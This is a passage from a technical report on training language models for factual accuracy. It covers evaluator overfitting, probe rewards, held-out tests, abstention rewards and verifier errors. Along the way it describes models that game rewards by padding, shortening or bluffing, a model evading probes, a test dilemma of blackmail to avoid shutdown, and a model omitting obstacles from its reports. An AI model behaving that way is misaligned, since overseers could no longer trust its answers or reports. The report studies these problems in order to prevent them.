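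### Factual evaluators as training signals

Several research teams have trained on one factual evaluator and measured the result with another. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, built an evaluator called FenCE from a small Llama 3 model. They trained it on claims that people had checked against documents. FenCE receives a claim and some evidence, and writes a short critique and a verdict. Xie and colleagues used it to train other models as follows:

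1. The model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. FenCE checks each claim in the answers against search results.
3. The model corrects the false claims. If it had said it did not know whether a claim was true, it deletes the claim instead, because training on barely known facts can encourage guessing.
4. FenCE scores the original and revised answers by their share of supported claims. The model then trains on the best answers, and on pairs of better and worse ones.

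| | Llama2-7B, before → after | Llama3-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims in biographies (FActScore) | 38.6% → 55.4% | 51.0% → 65.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 38.8% → 56.5% | 58.9% → 67.1% |

The Llama 3 model also gave more correct facts per biography, 20.4 instead of 17.8, so its score did not improve just because its biographies contained less information.

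The FActScore result is only partly independent of the training signal. Xie and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing, but FenCE was trained partly on FActScore's human labels, and they gathered evidence for the test with the same three search tools. The TruthfulQA result is better evidence because they scored it with that benchmark's own grader, although the training set included three questions from each of TruthfulQA's 38 categories.

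Additional rounds of revision kept raising the training answers' factuality scores from FenCE, but the trained model's test results stopped improving after the third round. A developer who tracked only the training answers' scores would have expected the model to keep improving.

### Gaps in the reward

Training against a factual score can also make answers worse in ways the score does not measure. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with VeriScore as a reward. VeriScore extracts checkable claims from an answer and looks them up with Google. When asked about a lawyer named Leon Wildes in an early experiment, the model said that he practised immigration law and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

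They compared several rewards on six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share supported, plus number supported | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
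| Share supported, plus relevance and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The second reward produced the best factual scores but the least useful answers. Chen and colleagues noticed this because they also measured usefulness, which the reward left out.

Chen and colleagues deliberately used different graders for training and testing. A fast version of VeriScore and a small Llama judge supplied the reward, while the original VeriScore and GPT-4o measured the results. They call this separation partial evidence against overfitting, which seems right, since both versions of VeriScore split answers into claims and search for support, so they probably share some blind spots, and no people checked the results. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the training and test graders further, with a reward that needs no search during training and a final test that checks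 claims against retrieved documents.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced five methods of training for factual accuracy, including Chen and colleagues' but not FenCE. None of the published results fully replicated. When the team applied each method to the same 8-billion-parameter model and used the same tests, none made the model substantially more factual.

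Training with the FAITH method produced the highest share of supported claims in biographies, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. It did this by shortening the answers, which averaged 0.4 supported claims compared with 12 for the untrained model. Training also lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA from 42% to 17%.

Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward, which ranks answers to factual prompts by their share of supported claims, scored the untrained model's answers higher than those of the model trained with FLAME. Across methods, the rewards often gave higher scores for length, format or brevity instead of what the benchmarks measured.

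These results are tentative. Amatya and colleagues trained each model only once, with less computing power than the original studies used, and ran Chen and colleagues' method for a tenth of its published training steps. The results also depended on the source of evidence. For models that wrote long answers, checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 points, a larger change than any of the training methods produced.

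### Rewards from a model's own activations

A developer can look for signs of error inside the model instead of checking each answer with an outside grader. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, used probes to train Google's open model Gemma-3-12B (*Features as Rewards*, 2026).

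Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled factual claims in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated. One set of probes, trained on these labels, flagged claims that were probably false, and Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. A second set, also trained on Gemini's labels, scored the retractions and corrections, and Gemma trained on those scores.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Gemma wrote 32 possible responses to each flagged claim, and the probes helped choose the best. Inserting retractions and corrections while Gemma was still writing an answer made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 of the 58 points. Resolving the flagged claims themselves accounted for another 13.

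Only 10 points of the reduction in hallucinations came from the trained model hallucinating less on its own. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by about 31%, so much of the benefit did not require training on the probes. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 instead of 63.6), so the 10-point gain did not come from making fewer claims.

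Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps. They estimated that an outside grader, Gemini with web search, would have cost about $344,000.

A model trained against a probe might learn to produce the same errors with activations that the probe doesn't detect. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. The trained model could then affect its reward only by changing what it wrote. After training, they compared probes run on the trained model's activations with probes run on the frozen copy's. The two sets of probes chose successful corrections and retractions at about the same rate.

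Goodfire's own summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, presents the probe as still usable for monitoring. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the concern that training against any method of reading a model's internals eventually makes that method less reliable. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further training could change the result. The probes that flagged false claims caught between 56% and 61% of hallucinations, but they were separate from those that supplied the reward, so their performance is weaker evidence that a probe stays reliable after a model is trained against it.

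The 58% figure also needs an independent check. Gemini graded the final answers with the same prompts and tools that had labelled the probes' training data, so its mistakes may affect both the reward and the test. Prasad and colleagues inspected some of the results by hand, which reduces but does not remove this risk.

### Training on questions like the test

A developer can weaken an evaluator without training on its questions or its grader. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a test of behaviour. The test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it can pursue its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

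The team wrote thousands of dilemmas like those in the test and trained the model on examples in which it behaved well, which lowered the rate to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data. But this training did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehaviour.

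In a quite different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of this data improved the test score as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases like the test is risky because it can hide a problem without fixing much of it.

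They make an exception for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one kind of trick, where they think it sensible to train directly on the cases that matter. A factual equivalent might be confusing two drugs with similar names. Agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs is a much broader fault. A model trained on thousands of prompts in which users name the wrong capital city might do very well on new questions of the same form but still agree with a worried patient's mistake about a medicine.

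This experiment measured conduct, not accuracy, so the effect on accuracy may differ in size. Still, it suggests that developers should check the training data for similarities to the evaluator in format and subject, as well as for copied questions. The less similar the two are, the stronger the evidence that a better score reflects general improvement.

### Dividing evaluators into three groups

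In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose holding out whole tests, not just some of the questions within one test. They describe the intended behaviour as a large collection of requirements, each with its own measure, type of example and minimum standard. The developer trains on some requirements and checks the finished model on others. A factual requirement might be at least 70% accuracy on medical questions, or a drop of no more than 5 points when users state a false belief.

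Their mathematics shows roughly how much testing this takes. Suppose a developer draws 60 requirements at random from a pool and checks each with 139 fresh examples, 8,340 in all. A model that misses more than 10% of the pool's requirements by over 5 points has less than a 5% chance of passing all 60. A good model needs some margin on every requirement, or it will probably fail one by chance. The guarantee covers only the pool, so it doesn't help with a kind of error that nobody included.

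Most developers will have far fewer tests, but can still divide them by use:

| Group | Use | What a better score shows | Suitable evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on | Supplies rewards or training examples | Training worked as intended on this measure | Cheap tests that are hard to pass without being accurate, such as new questions with exact answers |
| Used to choose | Compares checkpoints and training methods | Probably a real gain, but somewhat overstated | Private questions that are quick to run and have a different grader |
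| Opened once before release | Tests the chosen checkpoint | An unbiased estimate for this kind of question | New questions, expert-checked long answers and conversations |

An evaluator that is easy to exploit can still be useful in the second or third group, because a model that never trained on it has had little chance to learn its weaknesses. Expert labels that the developer uses to correct training belong in the first group.

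The final group should cover every subject that matters for the release, and at least one format that the other groups lack. For example, if the developer trains on short questions and uses long answers to choose between checkpoints, the final group could add conversations in which users state mistaken beliefs. The developer should choose the checkpoint and set the pass mark before opening the final group.

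A developer can move an evaluator from the final group to the choosing group, often by accident, and from there to training. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the running example were the final test. The developer reads the new checkpoint's 360 wrong answers, notices that many concern drug doses and adds training data about doses. The questions have now guided training, so the next checkpoint needs a new final test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua likewise require further independent evaluation, or an analysis that accounts for the selection, once a developer has used a test to choose or change a model.

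A developer who abandons a failed checkpoint without reading any of its answers learns little more than that it failed. The developer can then reuse the test on a few more unrelated candidates, within the query limits described earlier.

Moving an evaluator into training makes sense when it has exposed a fault that the existing rewards miss and a replacement is ready. The replacement should cover the same subjects with new questions and, ideally, a different grader and sources. The developer should run the model on both sets of questions before training on the old one. If training then raises the model's score from 64% to 75% on the old questions but only from 65% to 68% on the new ones, most of the gain has not carried over.

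The developer can't return an evaluator to the final group for that model or any later version built from it. They could use it again for a separately trained model, as long as the new model's training data includes neither the questions nor outputs from the first model.

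## Finding which training updates carry a truth signal

Some training updates contain no check on truth, however a developer divides its evaluators between training and testing. The developer can find these gaps by listing every update, recording what each one checks, and estimating how many conversations it changes.

### Sorting updates by what they check

| Check in the update | Example | What a high score establishes |
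|---|---|---|
| A program that verifies the answer | Arithmetic problems | The answer is correct |
| A reference answer or document | Short factual questions with an answer key | The answer agrees with the reference |
| A test that catches only some errors | Code run on a few public tests | The answer has none of the errors tested for |
| A model judge with a rubric | Medical advice marked against a checklist | The judge thinks the answer meets the criteria |
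| User approval | Thumbs-up clicks | Users liked the answer |
| Nothing | Fine-tuning for style | The answer resembles the examples |

Verifying programs and reference answers supply a truth signal if they are correct, but user approval and style tuning do not. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to make slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow professional conventions more closely, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A spreadsheet can follow every convention and still contain a wrong figure, so a reward for conventions alone would not measure accuracy.

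Tests that catch only some errors are harder to classify. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call a check one-sided if failing it reliably shows that an answer is wrong, but passing it does not show that the answer is right. They measured several such checks on answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B:

| Task | Check | Wrong answers caught | Passing answers that were wrong |
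|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and domain rules | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model looks for errors in its own answers | 12.5% | 46.3% |

The tests for TACO caught nearly as large a share of wrong answers as those for CodeContests, but most of the TACO answers that passed were still wrong because TACO is harder. The figures imply that only about 6% of the model's TACO answers were right, so even the small share of wrong answers that passed outnumbered the right ones. A developer therefore can't judge such a check only by the share of errors it catches.

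A model judge supplies a truth signal only if its rubric includes correctness and the judge can recognise errors. The developer can test this by taking correct answers, changing one fact in each and scoring both versions. If the score rarely falls, an update based on that judge's scores counts as carrying no truth signal, even if the rubric includes correctness.

### Calculating coverage

In this invented example, a developer combines six updates in one release. To see what each update changes, the developer reruns a sample of real prompts with and without it, ignoring differences that also appear when the same model answers the same prompt twice. The table lists 1,000 conversations that the release changed, each under the update that changed it most.

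| Update | Check | Truth signal | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | Verifying program | Yes | 70 |
| Short factual questions | Reference answers | Yes | 50 |
| Programming tasks | Public tests | Partial | 90 |
| Medical advice | Model judge, not yet validated | Unknown | 60 |
| Thumbs-up reward | User approval | No | 380 |
| Warmer style | None | No | 350 |

Two of the six updates carry a truth signal, so coverage by count is 33%. Those two account for only 120 of the 1,000 conversations, so coverage by affected conversations is 12%. If the developer also counted the programming and medical updates, coverage would rise to 67% by count but only 27% by affected conversations.

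The share of conversations matters more because it reflects what users receive. Suppose the two covered updates each raised accuracy by 5 points in the conversations they changed, and the other four each lowered it by 2 points. A simple average over the six updates would show a gain of 0.3 points, but accuracy across the affected conversations would fall by about 1.2 points (0.12 × 5 − 0.88 × 2), because the covered updates account for only 12% of those conversations.

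Coverage by count also depends on how the developer divides training into updates. Splitting the arithmetic update into five smaller ones would raise coverage from 33% to 60% without changing any answers.

Neither figure reflects how serious an error is. The medical update changes few conversations, but mistakes there could do more harm than mistakes in casual chat, so the developer should also report coverage separately for high-risk subjects. When coverage is low, the training scores can't show whether the model has become less accurate, so the developer has to rely on the held-out evaluator.

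### Testing updates alone and in combination

Testing each update alone shows which one causes a loss, but the effects do not always add up. A thumbs-up reward might make the model agree with users more often, and a warmer style might make it reluctant to correct them. On 1,000 questions in which users state a false belief, the results might be:

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Current model | 650 |
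| With the thumbs-up reward | 640 |
| With the warmer style | 635 |
| With both | 580 |

The separate losses add up to 25 answers, but the combined loss is 70. A developer who tested each update alone might accept both. OpenAI suspected that this kind of interaction contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o release, which a later section covers.

Testing only the combination, however, can hide the damage done by one update. If a factual reward adds 30 correct answers and a style update removes 25, the combined model gains 5, but the developer could have gained 30 by leaving out the style update.

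Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, give an example of one part of training affecting another. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on half mathematics and half conversation. When they scored the mathematics half with an exact checker instead of a reward model, accuracy on one mathematics test rose from 78.6% to 81.0%. But the model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.0% to 46.5%, even though the conversation prompts and their reward model stayed the same.

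Six updates can form 64 combinations, which is usually too many to train and test. A developer can instead test 14 versions: the current model, each update alone, all six together, and all six with one left out at a time. Leaving an update out shows its effect in the presence of the others, which the developer needs to know when deciding whether to drop it.

### Whether truthfulness carries over between subjects

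Low coverage would matter less if a model that learned to be truthful in checked subjects became more truthful everywhere. Reasoning models provide a natural case to examine, because developers train them heavily on problems with checkable answers. When OpenAI released two such models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025, its system card compared them with the earlier o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people:

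| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less. It explained o3's results by saying that the model makes more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones. If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a hallucinated answer to 37% of them, and o3 to 8%. When they answered, o1 was right about 75% of the time and o3 about 64%. Their hallucination rates were closer on SimpleQA, at 51% for o3 and 44% for o1.

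This comparison can't show that training on checkable problems caused the extra errors. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning too, the models differ in other ways, and the company said it needed more research to understand the cause.

In a more controlled test, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. After training, the models almost never gave that reply, even to unanswerable questions.

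In a second version of the training, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for instance by deleting a necessary number, and rewarded the model for abstaining on them. The table compares the two versions. The unanswerable factual questions come from the SelfAware set and include "Where are all aliens located?"

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions: ordinary → modified training | Accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic: ordinary → modified training |
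|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

So a habit learned in mathematics carried over to factual questions, whether the training discouraged or encouraged abstention. But a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100% on these factual questions. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy on answerable questions only in mathematics, so their results do not show that the models learned to recognise which facts they knew. Manual checks of a sample also found that about 13% of their unanswerable problems did not meet the requirements.

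In newer models, knowledge and the tendency to abstain can still change separately. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly in November 2025, 14 points above the previous record. But when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 88% of the time, the same rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 4 Carbon's low error rate, described earlier, shows that a model can be highly accurate without guessing often.

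A model can also become less honest while its skills improve. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on its tests of professional work. Its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found the two models similar on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault that a factual quiz would not reveal.

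The skills themselves carry over more readily. Yin and colleagues found that training on conversations with a reward model raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as much as training on mathematics with an exact checker (79.8%). Training on mathematics also improved conversation, though much less than training on conversations did. But they scored conversation by how often a language model preferred the answers, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the answers were more truthful. On GPQA, a small set of difficult science questions that require factual knowledge, accuracy stayed at 43.4% after the mathematics training.

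*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a possible reason why training on factual questions might not prevent sycophancy. In its tests on Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on the model's activations for one of five types of true and false statement worked well on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies. Probes trained on all the datasets together did well on sycophancy too, so the model has some internal signal of truth that covers both the five types and sycophantic lies.

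Factual statements and sycophancy matched more closely in the pretrained models than in the chat models made from them, so post-training seems to separate the two. This is evidence about how models represent truth, but it doesn't directly test whether training on one kind of question improves answers to another. It is still a good reason to test sycophancy separately, even after an update with an excellent factual reward.

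### Rewarding abstention

When the developer has reference answers, the simplest improvement is to reward abstentions and errors differently. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the confidence rule described earlier with a threshold of 50%, so a model earns the most reward by answering only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

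In group-relative training, the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention, the model learns nothing from a reward that scores both −1, because neither is above average. The three-valued reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The same group then averages −0.5, so training reinforces the abstention. If the group contains a correct answer and an abstention, the average is 0.5 and training reinforces the correct answer.

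The table shows averages over four question sets for Llama-3.1-8B. "Two-valued" means training with +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| No documents, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| No documents, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% |
| With retrieved documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% |
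| With retrieved documents, two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| With retrieved documents, three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Without documents, the three-valued reward more than halved the errors but did not increase the number of correct answers, so the model had mainly learned when to abstain. With documents, it also answered more questions correctly. The two-valued reward produced more correct answers in both settings, but almost no abstentions.

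When the model had documents, wrong answers fell on all four question sets, for example from 43.5% to 19.4% on CRAG and from 73.0% to 15.9% on MuSiQue. Wei and colleagues' method makes better use of existing truth signals, but it still requires a reference answer for every training question, so it doesn't extend those signals to new subjects.

### Checking ordinary answers against documents

Most conversations have no reference answer, but a developer can often find documents about the same subject. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used this to create a reward for ordinary user requests:

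1. They select real prompts that call for factual answers.
2. They save up to ten relevant web pages for each prompt, and drop prompts with fewer than three.
3. During training, a search program picks the most relevant passages for each answer.
4. A language model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with those passages. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

They trained Qwen3-8B this way, which reduced the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%. These answers contained almost as many correct claims as before, so the model had not improved just by writing less. On short questions, where the model could abstain, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a reward based on the share of supported claims.

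An all-or-nothing reward creates some pressure to write less. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five independent claims has a 77% chance of containing no errors, and one with ten has a 60% chance. A penalty for drifting from the original model helps counter this. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general skills. Using those tests to select the final model may slightly inflate its scores on them.

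This method extends coverage only to subjects with good documents. A false claim receives the full reward if none of the saved pages mention it. Dropping prompts with few documents also removes obscure subjects, where models are more likely to invent details.

A method that takes less compute scores each sentence by how often its subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. In *Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) use a very small model to identify the subject and object, then count how often they appear close together. A sentence loses 0.3 points if the count is zero and gains 0.1 if it is 20 or more. They add this score to a larger reward for the final answer, which still requires an answer key.

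Fan, Hao and colleagues found that the method improved accuracy for all six models they tested on all five question sets. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, average accuracy rose from 30.6% to 35.3%. Training took 3.2 hours on average, compared with 14.5 to 29.5 hours for four methods that use language models as checkers, although the researchers ran those four with reduced settings to limit computation.

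They also labelled 700 sentences by hand to see how well the count predicts truth. Sentences with a count of zero were correct 23% of the time, and those with a count of 20 or more were correct 81% of the time. The count is useful but often wrong, partly because it ignores the relation between the two terms. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, but "Marie Curie was born in Paris" would probably get a high count because Wikipedia often mentions her and Paris together.

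The reward for the final answer is also −1 whether the model abstains or answers wrongly, and the Qwen models abstained much less often after training. Fan, Hao and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to correct answers on questions that the models used to decline, but a developer should still count wrong answers separately.

### Learning only from failures

A one-sided check gives reliable evidence only when an answer fails, so Xu, He and colleagues train only on the failures. Their method makes rejected answers less probable but never directly rewards an answer for passing. This effect weakens as a rejected answer's probability falls below its level in the original model.

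Making one answer less probable makes others more probable, and those could also be wrong. The method therefore scales each correction by the share of the group that passed the check. If two of eight answers pass, each of the six failures receives a quarter of the full correction. If none pass, the model learns nothing from that group, because there is no sign that it has a better answer.

The average share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 46.9% to 52.9% across five sets of programming, logic and mathematics problems. Ordinary training, which rewards every answer that passes, reached 48.9%. Results for Qwen3-8B were similar, except that ordinary training did slightly better on the mathematics problems.

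A developer could apply the same idea to facts, for example by treating a contradiction with a reliable document as a failure and the lack of one as no evidence either way. But this has not been tested. Solving a problem once in 16 attempts is also a lenient measure, since a user usually gets one answer.

### Rewards that need no answers

The Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method originally designed for surveys, requires no answer key or documents. It asks respondents to give an answer and to predict how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, treat several responses from one model as the respondents. The main part of the reward for an answer is:

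log (share of responses that gave this answer / share that the responses predicted)

Suppose 40% of the responses say "true" and 60% say "false" after a user has argued for "false". If every response predicted that only 25% would say "true", then "true" scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and "false" scores log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The less common answer scores higher because it was more common than predicted. A second part of the reward encourages accurate predictions. When Mytsyk and colleagues removed that part, the method stopped reducing sycophancy.

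On the true-or-false questions, the model changed 4% of its answers under pressure from the user, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that train on correct answers had comparable results with considerably less computing power. The mathematical guarantees assume very large groups of responses that act as rational forecasters, and most of the evidence comes from questions with two possible answers.

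The reward also depends on what the model believes, not on what is true. A model that believes a common misconception could earn a high reward for resisting a user who correctly disputes it. An update with this reward can make a model more honest without making it more accurate. By the definition used here, the update has no truth signal, so it should not raise the coverage figure.

### When partial checks teach bluffing

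Partial checks can do harm when the unchecked answer is the safer choice for the model. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a model that has to say whether a program is correct. If the model reports a bug and gives an input that triggers it, a checker can confirm the claim, but a limited set of tests can't confirm that a program is correct.

They pay a reward r for a confirmed bug and b for saying "correct", whether or not that is true. If the model finds a valid example in a share p of its attempts on faulty programs, trying earns p × r on average, and bluffing always earns b. Honesty should therefore survive when:

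p × r / b > 1

For example, with p = 0.7, r = 1 and b = 0.8, trying earns 0.7 and bluffing earns 0.8, so training favours the bluff. Raising r to 1.3 makes trying worth 0.91 and reverses the incentive.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on logic problems, two code models and arithmetic problems with a reward for abstaining. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly every time. Most runs below 1 did, but some just below 1 did not, because practice made the model's attempts more successful. In one comparison at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with a real checker recovered. Four other runs rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all four collapsed into bluffing.

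The full rule raises the threshold to account for correct programs, because rewarding the model for calling them correct also makes it more likely to call faulty programs correct. Honesty can therefore fall at first, even when the ratio is slightly above 1. Rewarding bug-finding too heavily causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

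A possible remedy is to reward confirmed answers generously at first and reduce the reward once the model succeeds more often. In one setting, this kept three runs at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92, while runs trained at that ratio from the start fell to lows of between 4% and 15%. In another, a probe could still read the right answer from the activations of a model that had collapsed into bluffing, so the model had not simply lost the ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

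The same incentive could arise in a factual update. A developer might reward a model both for finding a false claim in a report and for saying it found none. If nobody can confirm that a report contains no false claims, saying it found none could become the model's easiest way to earn the reward.

### When training inflates the score

A partial check can also reward a model for adding material that the check ignores. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could calculate this damage exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why a computer system allowed or blocked a request. A program lists the facts that determined the decision, so it can score both whether the explanation includes those facts and whether it leaves out irrelevant ones.

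They trained the model with this exact score and with several flawed versions of it, for 150 steps each. The true score was 0.731 before training.

| Training reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact score (average of two runs) | 0.871 |
| Language model identifies the cited facts | 0.865 |
| Random errors on 5% of facts | 0.821 |
| Only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Only whether the relevant facts are included | 0.692 |
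| Random errors on 15% of facts (two runs) | 0.678 and 0.648 |

The recall-only reward, which checks only whether the relevant facts are included, ended at 0.974, while the true score fell to 0.692. The model had learned to cite more facts, relevant or not. A factual grader has the same weakness if it counts the expected facts in an answer but does not penalise invented ones.

The reward for the decision alone failed differently. The model almost always got the decision right, so the answers in a group usually all earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The developer would have seen a nearly perfect score throughout.

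Arunkumar and colleagues could predict these problems before training by comparing pairs of explanations with known true scores. The recall-only reward scored the worse explanation higher in 13% of pairs, and the reward for the decision alone did so in 50%, no better than chance. They also checked whether a flawed score was optimistic, meaning too high on average. In the original experiment, optimistic errors did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones at the same rate of wrong choices.

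When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models, rewards that ignored padding again did harm, but usually less, and they could not explain why. The general pattern is therefore better established than its size. All the tests used small models and one narrow kind of task.

### Why other studies find training robust to grading errors

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks, with language models of varying quality grading answers against detailed rubrics. Three expensive models then scored the results. On average, training Qwen3-8B with the cheap judge Gemma 4 26B gave a score 1 point below the best judge's, at about 1% of the estimated cost of grading with the expensive models. Training with an even cheaper judge gave a score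 2.7 points below the best judge's on average, but 6.2 points below on one set of medical tasks.

A judge's agreement with the expensive models did not reliably predict how well training with it would work. GPT oss 20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but training with GPT oss 20B gave a score of 37% on the medical tasks, compared with 46% when training with Grok. Very weak judges did make models worse. One left the smallest model well below its original score, and Qwen3-8B also got worse when it judged its own answers.

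These findings are compatible with the bluffing and padding experiments because different kinds of error have different effects. As with raters' mistakes, random errors only weaken the signal. If a grader reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, a correct answer still earns 0.8 on average and a wrong answer 0.2. Earlier work cited by Plesner and colleagues found that random error rates of up to 20% lowered programming performance by only about 1 point.

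The earlier example of a grader that accepts invented sources is different because its errors all favour one kind of answer, so training can make that kind of answer more common even if it is rare at first. The next section gives the theory of such accepted errors.

| Condition | Training tolerates the errors | Training makes the errors worse |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Errors are scattered | Errors favour one kind of answer |
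| Order of answers | Better answers usually still score higher | Padded or bluffed answers score at least as high |
| The model's alternatives | No easy behaviour exploits the errors | The model can easily produce the favoured behaviour |
| Penalties | The reward also penalises false or irrelevant material | The reward only counts what is present |

The amount of random error also matters. In the experiment with explanations, a 15% error rate lowered the true score. But the errors were applied separately to each of ten facts, so about 80% of explanations contained at least one, which is much more noise than reversing 15% of final verdicts.

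Plesner and colleagues did not analyse which mistakes their judges made, but it is plausible that most were harmless. The rubrics combine many criteria and can subtract points for bad content, so padding earns less reward than it would if only recall were rewarded. A language-model judge also did little harm in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, where it usually ranked the explanations correctly.

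The two studies also measured success differently. Arunkumar and colleagues could calculate the true score, but Plesner and colleagues relied on other language models, which might miss the same errors as the training judges. Plesner and colleagues also did not specifically test whether their models had learned to exploit the judges. Their results support using a cheap judge but do not show that the trained models' answers were true.

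Before using a partial check or model judge, a developer can test it on pairs of answers whose quality is known, including padded answers, bluffs and invented sources. If the medical judge in the six-update example passed this test, coverage would rise to 50% of updates but only 18% of affected conversations. The thumbs-up reward and the warmer style would still account for 730 of the 1,000 affected conversations, so the held-out evaluator should focus on the kinds of conversation those two updates change.

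## Using a small number of expert labels to correct training

When a training update has no reliable signal of whether outputs are true, a developer can pay experts to check a small share of the model's outputs and use their verdicts to correct the training. Each verdict, called an audit label, is a trusted judgement of whether one output is correct. Because experts are slow and expensive, the developer has to decide which outputs they should check and how to use the labels.

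### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training in which an automatic check, the verifier, gives each output a reward of 1 or 0. ("RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They sort outputs into three groups:

- Correct outputs, which the verifier accepts.
- Accepted errors, which are wrong but pass the verifier anyway.
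- Rejected outputs, which are wrong and fail.

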